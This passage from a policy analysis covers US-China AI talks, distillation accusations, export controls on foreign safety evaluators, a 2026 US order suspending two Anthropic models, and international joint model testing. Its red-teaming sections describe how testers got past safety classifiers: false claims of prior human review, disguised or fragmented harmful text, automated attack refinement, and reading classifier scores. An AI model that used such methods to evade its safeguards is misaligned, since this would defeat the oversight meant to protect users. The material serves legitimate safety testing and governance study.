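Official cooperation was slower to develop. The US and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Li (2026) thought there might be no official framework for cooperation on AI under President Trump. The two countries have since agreed, at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, after a second summit, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the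 US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

The next round of talks was due in November. Beforehand, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, which has ties to state television, listed three likely subjects in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: how to classify AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to bring in more countries. All three are protocols. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added a more sensitive one on 10 November, when he said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). But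 two governments can agree on what a developer should check before releasing a model without showing each other their tests.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the China-US AI dialogue as due that month.

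Former American officials told Chow that such talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. RAND makes a similar point about regulation. By early 2025 all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, and American policymakers, who had only discussed the idea, could learn from the experience. The Chinese presumably learn about American weaknesses too, but an estimate of what the United States loses by talking should also include what it gains.

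### The accusations of distillation

On 8 September 2026, less than three weeks before the two governments announced the dialogue, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. It requires a great many prompts but no access to the other model's weights. Answers that include the model's reasoning are especially useful because they show how it reached its conclusion.

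The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but they accuse these companies of breaking the American developers' terms of use and hiding who they were to do it on an "industrial scale". They say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) in millions of exchanges since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot allegedly trained its Kimi-K3 model partly on data from Fable 5, one of the two Anthropic models the June order covered.

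China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. A spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The reply is partly a denial and partly a defence. If distillation is normal practice, the companies may well have done much of what the agencies describe, and the dispute is about whether it was wrong.

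The American account also contains a mistake about dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025. This mistake does not refute the rest of the accusation, but it is a reason to want to see the evidence.

The dispute is about commercial access. The agencies' summary lists five routes: developers' own paid services, cloud providers, resellers, proxies that disguise a user's location, and premium subscriptions bought in bulk. None of them is a joint test, a research visit or a scientific exchange, so the accusations are not evidence that safety research leaks. Leaks from safety research may even matter less, because a company that can buy billions of tokens has little need to get them from a safety project. An evaluation that asks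 1,000 questions and gets 1,000 tokens back each time produces only a million tokens.

The comparison has limits, because red-teaming and long tests of AI agents produce far more text, and testers may have access to something that is not for sale, such as an unreleased model or one without safeguards. A developer worried about distillation by testers can cap each tester's usage and log the prompts, which would deal with most of the danger without excluding anyone by nationality.

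The accusations also make trust harder to build, but they did not stop the talks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported on 21 September that experts still saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity.

The agencies' proposed remedy could harm safety research. They advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use the service as heavily as they can, and to alter replies subtly when they suspect distillation. A researcher in Singapore who runs a large automated test from a new account might look like a distiller. If the company altered its replies to her, her results would be wrong and she would have no way of knowing. Companies could avoid this by letting safety researchers register before they start testing.

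### What evidence would settle the question

A joint project leaks a capability if it enables a rival to do something it could not have done by reading published papers, studying open models, distilling closed ones or working alone. Nobody has measured such leaks, but several kinds of study would help.

Developers could measure how much a safety method also improves a model's general capabilities. They would train two copies of the same model, one with the method and one without, and compare them on ordinary tasks and safety tests. If the method raised only the safety scores, RAND's worry about making models more capable would not apply to it, although a safer model might still encourage riskier use. If it raised both, the developer would know roughly how much capability it would give away by sharing the method.

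An AI institute could test elicitation techniques in a trial before sharing them. It would give several teams the same model and budget, and give half of them, chosen at random, the techniques as well. The difference between the two groups in what they could get the model to do would show how much the techniques help, at least for people of similar skill.

Researchers could also use past papers to test whether joint work gives away more than publication does. They could match safety papers by American and Chinese co-authors with similar papers by Americans alone, then compare how soon Chinese developers used the methods in each group. If the developers took up both equally quickly, publication was spreading the methods, and banning joint work would protect little. The study would be difficult because companies often keep their methods secret and because co-authors may already avoid sensitive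 topics.

Finally, governments and institutes could count known leaks from joint projects and publish the total alongside the number of projects, even if the details had to stay secret. A record with no leaks would offer only limited reassurance. If 20 exchanges passed without one, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 per cent per exchange. After 100 without a leak, that upper figure would fall to about 3 per cent. Both figures assume that somebody would have noticed any leak.

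## Export controls and foreign evaluators

An American company can break export law by sharing a safety test with a foreign colleague without a licence, even if the colleague never passes the information on. Most safety tests don't carry this risk, because questions about bias or false statements have nothing to do with weapons. The difficult cases are tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and some cyber tests, because the tester may be trying to get controlled information out of a model.

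### When a model's answer becomes an export

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use an item on the department's lists. In biology, this includes unpublished know-how for producing certain pathogens and toxins. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department controls "technical data" about military articles, including biological agents modified for military use.

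Neither definition depends on who or what produced the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that a model's answer can be controlled in the same way as an engineer's drawing. It describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute, an American legal organisation, asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions. An expert who had done export-control classifications for the State Department helped judge the answers. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one weapons category.

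Nobody built a way to check whether the answers were right, and the institute kept the categories secret, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The testers didn't try to get past any safeguards, as red-teamers routinely do, so a red-team exercise on weapons would probably produce more export-controlled information. Bloomfield wrote the article with two colleagues, and two of the three also work at the Law Reform Institute. Much of the published legal analysis therefore comes from one small group, and the agencies have not confirmed it in guidance.

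Both regimes exclude some public information. Under the EAR, "published" information is anything the public can get without restrictions on passing it on, which covers most websites. The ITAR's "public domain" exclusion covers only certain channels, such as bookshops, libraries and university research of the kind that researchers ordinarily publish. A confidential test report generally qualifies for neither exclusion. A model's answer doesn't qualify just because anyone could have asked the question, since the model wrote it for one user. A model can also combine scattered public facts into information that no publication contains, and testers are looking for that ability.

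A separate exclusion covers fundamental research. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the EAR don't apply to results that researchers intend to publish, provided they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions on them. A developer that sponsors a university study may check the paper for its own secrets without affecting the exclusion. But the EAR can apply to any result the researchers decide to withhold, and the exclusion doesn't cover controlled technology that others give them to work with. This puts careful researchers at a disadvantage, because a team that withholds hazardous details, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends, loses an exclusion that it could have kept by publishing them.

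The last step is to work out which country a deemed export goes to. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, it goes to the country where the foreign person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so a British citizen who used to be a Chinese citizen counts as British. Boston College's guide *Key Definitions* explains that the ITAR treat the release as an export to every country where the person has ever been a citizen, so she would count as both British and Chinese.

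### The same test with a British and a Chinese colleague

Suppose the American tester from earlier emails a colleague in Palo Alto the results of a biological test in which the model described an unpublished way to make a toxin on the Commerce Department's list. If the colleague is British, the tester probably doesn't need a licence. Bureau of Industry and Security guidance requires one only if sending the same technology to the colleague's home country would require it. Britain belongs to the Australia Group, 43 countries that work together to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons, and the bureau's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) removed controls on specified pathogens and toxins going to the group's members.

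Despite the allowance, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.2 Proliferation of chemical and biological weapons* still requires a licence to send certain toxins and genetic elements to any destination, including Britain. The tester would have to find out whether know-how about them needs one too. A licence exception called GOV might help if his colleague worked for the British government. It covers foreign agencies that work with the United States or an ally on biodefence or on preventing the spread of weapons, but only for official use. It would not cover a British academic or a company employee.

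If the model's answer is about a military agent instead, the ITAR apply, and the company needs State Department authorisation before the tester sends the email.

Now suppose the colleague is a Chinese citizen without a green card. Under the EAR, the company must apply for a licence that covers only her. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks for her passport, visa, work authorisation and résumé, a letter of explanation, and a technology control plan, the company's written procedure for who may access controlled technology. Locke Lord (2024), a law firm, notes that BIS generally approves deemed-export applications unless it sees an unacceptable risk that the technology will reach someone unauthorised, but her chances of being allowed to see a weapons test may well be worse than those of applicants in general. Under the ITAR she has almost no chance, because, as Just Security's *Vetting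 Foreign AI Talent* points out, the State Department has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals.

| Colleague in California | Dual-use information (EAR) | Military information (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|
| British citizen | Usually no licence, with some exceptions | Authorisation needed |
| Chinese citizen | Individual licence needed | Policy of denial |
| Anyone with a green card | No licence | No authorisation |

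The tester can't always tell in advance which column an answer will fall into. A cautious company would therefore get State Department authorisation for the British colleague before the test begins, and keep the Chinese colleague out of any test designed to draw out weapons information, though she could still use the model for other work. This excludes far fewer people than a ban on foreign staff would, but it excludes them from the tests where a missed danger could do the most harm.

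American evaluators also face legal uncertainty, because the Export Administration Regulations forbid Americans anywhere in the world to do anything they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think a good-faith safety test should not count as such assistance, but they want the Bureau of Industry and Security to confirm this, since testers who get a model to describe a weapon might reasonably want official assurance.

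### A month for a licence, weeks for a test

Bloomfield and colleagues' main practical complaint is delay. Suppose a developer has four weeks to test a model, and a licence for an outside specialist takes five. Even if the developer applies on the first day, the specialist can't start until a week after testing ends. One round of testing may also need several authorisations, from two agencies, for people of different nationalities.

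However, both agencies can approve repeated transfers to a named person for several years, so a developer with a regular British red-teamer has to wait only once. The delay is mainly a problem when a company needs a specialist it didn't anticipate needing, for example because a model turned out to be good at one branch of biology.

At least one developer has complained officially. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked the White House science office to have BIS and the State Department issue general authorisations for safety work in CBRN and other sensitive areas, or confirm that companies didn't need them (Lehane, 2025). Vetted staff could then run tests without waiting for individual licences. The request is one bullet point in an eleven-page document mostly about energy and industry, and it doesn't identify any test that OpenAI delayed or any expert that OpenAI left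 out.

Bloomfield and colleagues don't identify one either, and some of their evidence suggests that joint work with allies continues. Developers regularly use the British institute as an outside tester, and researchers in the United States, Switzerland and Britain jointly found and helped fix weaknesses in the screening of synthetic DNA orders. The existing rules clearly don't stop all such work. How often a company has gone without a foreign specialist and not disclosed it is unknown. A short survey of developers' safety teams could find out, and companies that want the rules changed would have a reason to answer it.

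### The order of 12 June 2026

The ordinary rules control particular pieces of information. In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to control the use of two whole models.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the British institute, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours before the release trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

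Then researchers at Amazon got Fable to do some cybersecurity work that its safeguards should have blocked, and the government learned of their report. The British institute was also testing the safeguards that week and had found partial ways around them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), though the Amazon report seems to have been what alarmed officials.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence for any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, under threat of criminal and civil penalties. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone.

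Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision the way they would a licence application, because the rules did not require this for a letter to a single company. The administration also complained that Anthropic had not taken the bypass seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

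Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, that the government had given it no written details, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new model from any company. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June, added that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. One flaw came with a demonstration of how an attacker could exploit it, and every model the company tried could produce that too. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had a great deal to lose, having just filed to sell shares after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. But if the results are right, blocking Fable kept very little from an attacker who could use another model.

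Some outsiders defended the order. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, sets out the case for stopping access first and settling the technical facts later, on the grounds that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that an advanced AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. On the other side, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, and four members of Congress from both parties asked for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria for restoring access, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency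 on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026).

The government's worry about China had some basis. In September, US agencies accused Moonshot of training a model partly on data from Fable 5. But the order also covered every Briton and Canadian, including those Anthropic had already hired and could identify, and the stated reason hardly explains why. Stopping everyone was quicker than sorting people. That is a fair defence of the first few days, but a weaker one of the two weeks that foreign staff had to wait.

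#### Is using a model an export?

The order's legal basis was questionable. It relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using that rule to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. The order also relied on the Commerce Department's power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, a power the department had apparently never used.

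Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who uses a model over the internet probably receives no technology at all, because she sees its answers but never its weights, architecture or code. It compares this with ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States source code, which people can read, is a deemed export. Giving her object code, which a computer runs, is not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The government could reply that distillation lets users copy a model's abilities through its answers, but under the object-code precedent, the possibility of laborious copying isn't enough to make access an export.

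Lawyers may disagree about whether using a model counts as an export. If it does not, a foreign evaluator with black-box access has to worry only about controlled information in particular answers. An evaluator who receives the weights has probably received technology on either view, so the deepest and most useful tests carry the most legal risk. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the controls a week later.

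#### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. The 26 June exemptions let Anthropic's foreign staff and some partners use Mythos again, though Lutnick reserved the right to change the partner list at any time. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

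By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It had also promised the US government expanded early access to important new models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research. It isn't clear which of these changed the government's mind. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatility undercuts safety and governance worldwide. A foreign institute would find it hard to plan a three-month study of a model that might become illegal to use before the study ends.

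The end of the licence requirement did not immediately restore everyone's access. On 30 June Mythos was available again to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still discussing its international partners with the government. In September, Britain's institute lost early access to new models because of a White House request rather than an export control.

### What safety work the order interrupted

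The June order very probably interrupted some safety tests, but no public account names one that was abandoned, postponed or run without a foreign colleague because of it. The British institute had been attacking Fable's safeguards days before the shutdown, and Anthropic had just doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. Any foreign persons among these people lost access to Mythos for 14 days and to Fable for 18.

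Some outside testing continued during the shutdown. CAISI, the American institute, tested both the old safeguards and the new filter. Anthropic did not build the filter until after 12 June, so CAISI must have had access while the public had none. Anthropic also wrote on 30 June that expert safety researchers were continuing to red-team Fable, but it did not name them or their countries. The only outside tester known to have worked during the shutdown was therefore a US government body.

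The order also led to some safety work by making Anthropic repair the bypass quickly. Whether this was a good use of those weeks depends on what the same people would otherwise have found, which only Anthropic and its testers could say. The British institute could answer part of the question by publishing the dates it had access and what it had planned to do.

### Export controls as a reason to test

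Export controls can also encourage testing, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. If a released model gives a foreign user controlled information, the company that runs it is probably the exporter. Civil liability is strict, so the company can be liable even if the user tricked the model. A developer therefore has a financial reason to test before release what its model will reveal about weapons.

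This is a benefit, but the incentive covers only controlled information. It gives a company no reason to check whether a model deceives its users. The incentive also depends on companies expecting the agencies to act. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

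That order presumably made the threat more credible. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS could limit a model's spread if they ignored the voluntary previews in the June executive order. But the threat gives companies a reason to test with American officials specifically. The US government was the only government to which Anthropic made testing commitments on 30 June. The threat may well increase testing overall while reducing the share done by foreign evaluators.

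The June case could also discourage companies from letting outsiders look for weaknesses, since Anthropic had tested extensively and still lost its product over one outside report. So far, though, Anthropic has invited researchers to submit new bypasses and has been drafting a severity scale for them with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A shared scale might also help governments, which have no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be before they act.

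### Guidance, safe harbours and vetting

The easiest remedy is official guidance. Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS and the State Department to explain which licences suit a biological test, promise answers by a fixed date, and confirm that testing a model does not count as helping to build a weapon. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical thresholds at which a model becomes a concern. Guidance would help most where companies exclude foreigners because they are unsure of the rules. It would not help the Chinese colleague under the ITAR, because the rule in her case is already clear.

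A safe harbour would go further by letting approved organisations run tests with foreign specialists without a licence for each one. Bloomfield and colleagues would limit it to people from low-risk countries and require staff screening, records that the government could inspect, and regular audits. This would remove most of the delay for a British or Canadian expert. OpenAI's looser version would require only that staff be vetted and that companies act responsibly. The stricter version seems better, partly because it has a chance of being accepted and partly because inspectors could use the records to find out whether testers leak information.

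Neither remedy appears to have been adopted by July 2026. Just Security was still calling for a public framework after the June order ended. Kessler expected more rules on the release of advanced models, but told Congress that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". The White House's August testing framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether it addresses foreign testers.

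Technology control plans require no change in the law, and defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used them for decades. BIS looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. An AI company would have to adapt the information security element, because a model can generate controlled information that was never in a file. Just Security therefore recommends logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

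It also proposes vetting people according to the damage they could do. Most staff would only have their immigration status checked and be screened against official lists. Anyone who ran CBRN or cyber tests, or used unreleased models, would be asked about regular travel to certain countries, business ties there and contact with those countries' officials. The few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would get the most thorough checks. An evaluator would normally be in the middle group, but a red-teamer who needs a model without safeguards might belong in the group with the most thorough checks.

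Such vetting is fairer than judging people by nationality, and probably more accurate. But a company still needs a licence where the regulations require one, however well it has screened the employee. In California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background must also tell the person what the inquiry covers, get their written consent and let them request a copy of the report. One counterintelligence specialist told the Senate that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all.

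The federal government could do the sensitive part of vetting staff itself. About a week before the order to Anthropic, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on securing their most advanced models, and listed help with vetting staff as one option. An agency could protect its intelligence sources by keeping its evidence secret and sending the company only a recommendation. But an employee who lost access might never learn why, so the scheme would need some form of appeal. In July, Just Security still described this help as a possibility, not as something companies were receiving.

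Most of these proposals are for employees, but an outside evaluator may work with a developer for three weeks and then move to a competitor. A tester at the British institute is also unlikely to want American intelligence officers to investigate her, and her own government has probably vetted her already. Part of the ITAR accepts clearance by a foreign worker's host government for some transfers, and a safe harbour could accept the same kind of clearance for staff of allied AI institutes.

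The order applied to every foreign person, vetted or not, so vetting alone would not have prevented the shutdown in June. A list of safety testers whose citizenship Anthropic had already checked would have helped more. The company could have kept the Americans on the list working from the first evening, and officials could have exempted the others by name within days.

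## Joint testing and access to unreleased models

Government institutes from different countries have tested AI models together since 2024, mostly using publicly available models. Export orders and White House requests hardly affect that work, but they matter much more for red-teaming unreleased models, because foreign testers can use only what the developer, and increasingly the developer's government, allows. British testers learned in September 2026 that they could lose this access quickly.

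### Three exercises on public models

The International Network began with a trial run in October and November 2024, shortly before its first meeting in San Francisco. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they used three public benchmarks: school mathematics problems (GSM8K), reading questions that sometimes have no answer in the text (SQuAD2.0), and a set of questions in 14 languages (MMMLU). The first two were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but that didn't matter because the institutes wanted to know whether separate teams could run the same test and get the same result.

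The teams initially got different results on the mathematics problems. Singapore's team scored the model at 89.9 per cent, the British team at 94.8 and the American team at 96.4, although the Singaporean and American teams had given it the same eight worked examples. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the differences to how each team's software picked the final answer out of the text and to limits on how long the model could reason. After they fixed these issues, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

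The Americans had reported a margin of error of 0.5 points, and the original gap between their score and Singapore's was 13 times as large. That margin covers only chance variation, not mistakes in the set-up. Someone who saw only the scores and margins would have been confident that the two teams had tested different models.

On the reading test, the teams deliberately used different instructions. They scored the model by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of its answer is correct) and recall (how much of the correct answer it gives). The British team gave basic instructions with no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore's team added four examples, and it scored 77.5. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining the instructions, and it scored 82.7. All three scores are correct, but they measure what the model does with different amounts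 of help. In a safety test, a team that makes little effort may report that a model can't do something a patient attacker could get it to do.

Only the Americans ran the multilingual test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but all the test's examples of reasoning were in English, so the test may have caused part of the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

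The second exercise, in February 2025, checked whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the exercise, which was led by Singapore, Japan and Britain and included institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea.

The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest and involved the same nine members. They tested agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands. Singapore led one on whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. It used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. France and Kenya wrote new tasks and tools. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's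 marking in English, and six countries translated the material and marked the answers in their own languages. The other strand was on hacking. The British, Australian and EU teams ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the transcripts.

Agents passed about 40 per cent of the safety tasks in English. The better of the two models reached about 57 per cent in its best language. The highest pass rates, for a few combinations of model and type of risk, were 60 to 70 per cent, compared with about 99 per cent in the earlier exercise, which tested conversation. The exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that large probably means safeguards designed for conversation work less well when a model can act as an agent.

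The teams also had two other models mark the answers. One disagreed with the human markers in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent. In most languages the models were more lenient because they missed nuances and inconsistencies, so people who could read the languages were still essential. A large country could hire such people at home, though, so the exercise is better evidence that sharing the work is convenient than that foreign institutes are irreplaceable.

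The hacking strand produced advice on test settings. Each agent got ten attempts at a task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and doubling the token limit led to almost no extra successes. Making the models' choices more random lowered one model's performance and barely affected the other's. The agents ran into bugs in the test computers in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so the tests may have understated what they could do.

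National institutes can also bring other researchers into international work. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists five organisations that contributed to Australia's part, including a university institute and the data-science arm of the national research agency. A mandate to spend testing money on domestic groups like these would not have conflicted with the joint exercise.

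### What public models are good enough for

Llama was the only model in the first exercise, and both models in the hacking strand were also open. Singapore's strand used one open-weight and one closed model as agents, and one of each to mark the answers. No account of the exercises mentions an unreleased model. An institute in Nairobi could therefore take part without the US government's permission, and outsiders can repeat much of the work.

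However, methods that suit weaker models may fail on stronger ones. UK AISI warns that more capable models might make good use of a larger token limit, and thinks they would probably have found ways around the bugs. Leading open models also trail closed ones by some months, so evaluators limited to open models would learn how to test a given level of hacking ability that much later. Evaluation science could still progress, but it would lag behind the models that worry people most.

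The Network also continued its joint testing, apparently without the United States, which had helped lead the first exercise but doesn't appear among the participants in the second or third. Both took place after President Trump returned to office. The United States remained a member, and in December 2025 the Network adopted its present name, dropping "safety". In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, which is for outside evaluators. According to the AI Security Institute, the guide builds on a publication by NIST, the American standards agency. The United States therefore still influences how the other members test.

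Much of the guide's advice would have prevented the confusion of 2024. It covers the settings used to produce answers, the criteria for scoring them, and how to keep logs and find bugs. Other governments can adopt this advice whether or not the US government gives them access to a new model.

China's absence has had less effect on this work than one might expect. The members tested agents in Mandarin without a Chinese institute, and they can download Chinese open-weight models. But they lack Chinese testers' experience and any assurance that Chinese institutes measure danger in the same way. Secrecy is a poor reason to exclude China from exercises like these, since public benchmarks and downloadable models reveal almost nothing confidential. Governments that want a first joint test with China could repeat the 2024 exercise.

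### What red-teamers of an unreleased model receive

Anthropic's work with the American and British institutes in 2025 required far more trust. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how both institutes tested early versions of the company's classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block harmful requests or answers. They attacked the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before and after release.

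The institutes received several versions of the models, ranging from one with no safeguards to one with all of them. Red-teamers can start with the unprotected version to learn what the model is capable of and what a truly harmful answer looks like. They then add the safeguards back and try to get the same answer past them. Without the first step, they can't always tell whether an attack failed because the safeguard worked or because the model was incapable of giving the answer.

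Anthropic also gave the testers the design of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses, its detailed rules on forbidden content, and the classifiers' scores during testing. If a classifier rates one prompt 0.95 for danger and a reworded version 0.70, and blocks both, a tester who sees the scores knows that the rewording helped and can build on it, while an ordinary user sees only two refusals. The company and the institutes were in contact daily at critical times.

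The testers got past the classifiers with attacks that falsely claimed a person had already reviewed the content, disguised harmful text, or split it into innocent-looking pieces. They also built a system that improved attacks automatically. One of their jailbreaks worked so broadly that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of just blocking that jailbreak.

An outsider with a public account could have found some of these weaknesses, and Anthropic also pays members of the public to report them. But with deeper access, the testers had a better idea of where to look and could report a flaw while the company was still designing the defence. Such access is also a serious security risk, because an attacker would most want the unprotected version of the model and the list of weaknesses. Red-teaming therefore depends on permission in a way that the Network's exercises do not.

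Anthropic credits the two institutes jointly, so its account doesn't show whether the British found anything the Americans had missed. Better evidence came in June 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that members of the public had spent over 1,000 hours attacking Fable's new safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which in effect removes all of a model's safeguards. Outside red-teaming organisations did not find one for long agent tasks either, but the British institute made progress towards one in a brief initial period of testing.

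This is the clearest published sign that a foreign institute can find something that other testers miss. It is only one case, and the British testing was unfinished when Anthropic released the model. Early access therefore warned the company but gave Britain no power over the release. The American testers' findings are known mainly from Anthropic, which wrote on 30 June that CAISI considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

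The British institute also publishes its findings, which helps people outside both governments. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, was the first to complete its 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. UK AISI warned that the model could exploit poorly defended systems, and advised organisations to apply security updates and control access. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* relays reports that in June administration officials told CAISI to stop making its evaluations public. If only American officials are allowed to test a model first, other countries may have to rely on the developer's claims about what it can do.

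### How American testing became the first step

For about two years the US government tested models under voluntary agreements. Its institute signed the first with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said the older agreements had been updated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

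In his executive order of 2 June, President Trump requested previews of models starting 30 days before their general release. The Center for AI Safety notes that he divided responsibility for testing among several security bodies, including the National Security Agency, instead of giving CAISI the central role. This arrangement was worse for allied institutes, because CAISI was their counterpart in the Network, and intelligence agencies usually share less.

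The order ruled out a "licensing regime", but *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reported that, at the end of June, OpenAI executives said no voluntary framework existed yet. The administration had nevertheless asked the company to limit its next release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Anthropic had lost two models to the export order less than two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason not to treat the request as optional. By mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

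The White House finished its framework by the deadline in early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary cybersecurity assessments for companies. The administration plans to review only closed models, according to people who spoke about a private meeting with the companies (GigaLaw, *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*).

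A 30-day period leaves little time for two governments to test one after the other. If the British must wait for American testers to finish, and the Americans take 25 days, the British have five days before release. If the Americans take all 30, the British have none, even if nobody decided to exclude them.

### The dispute over British access

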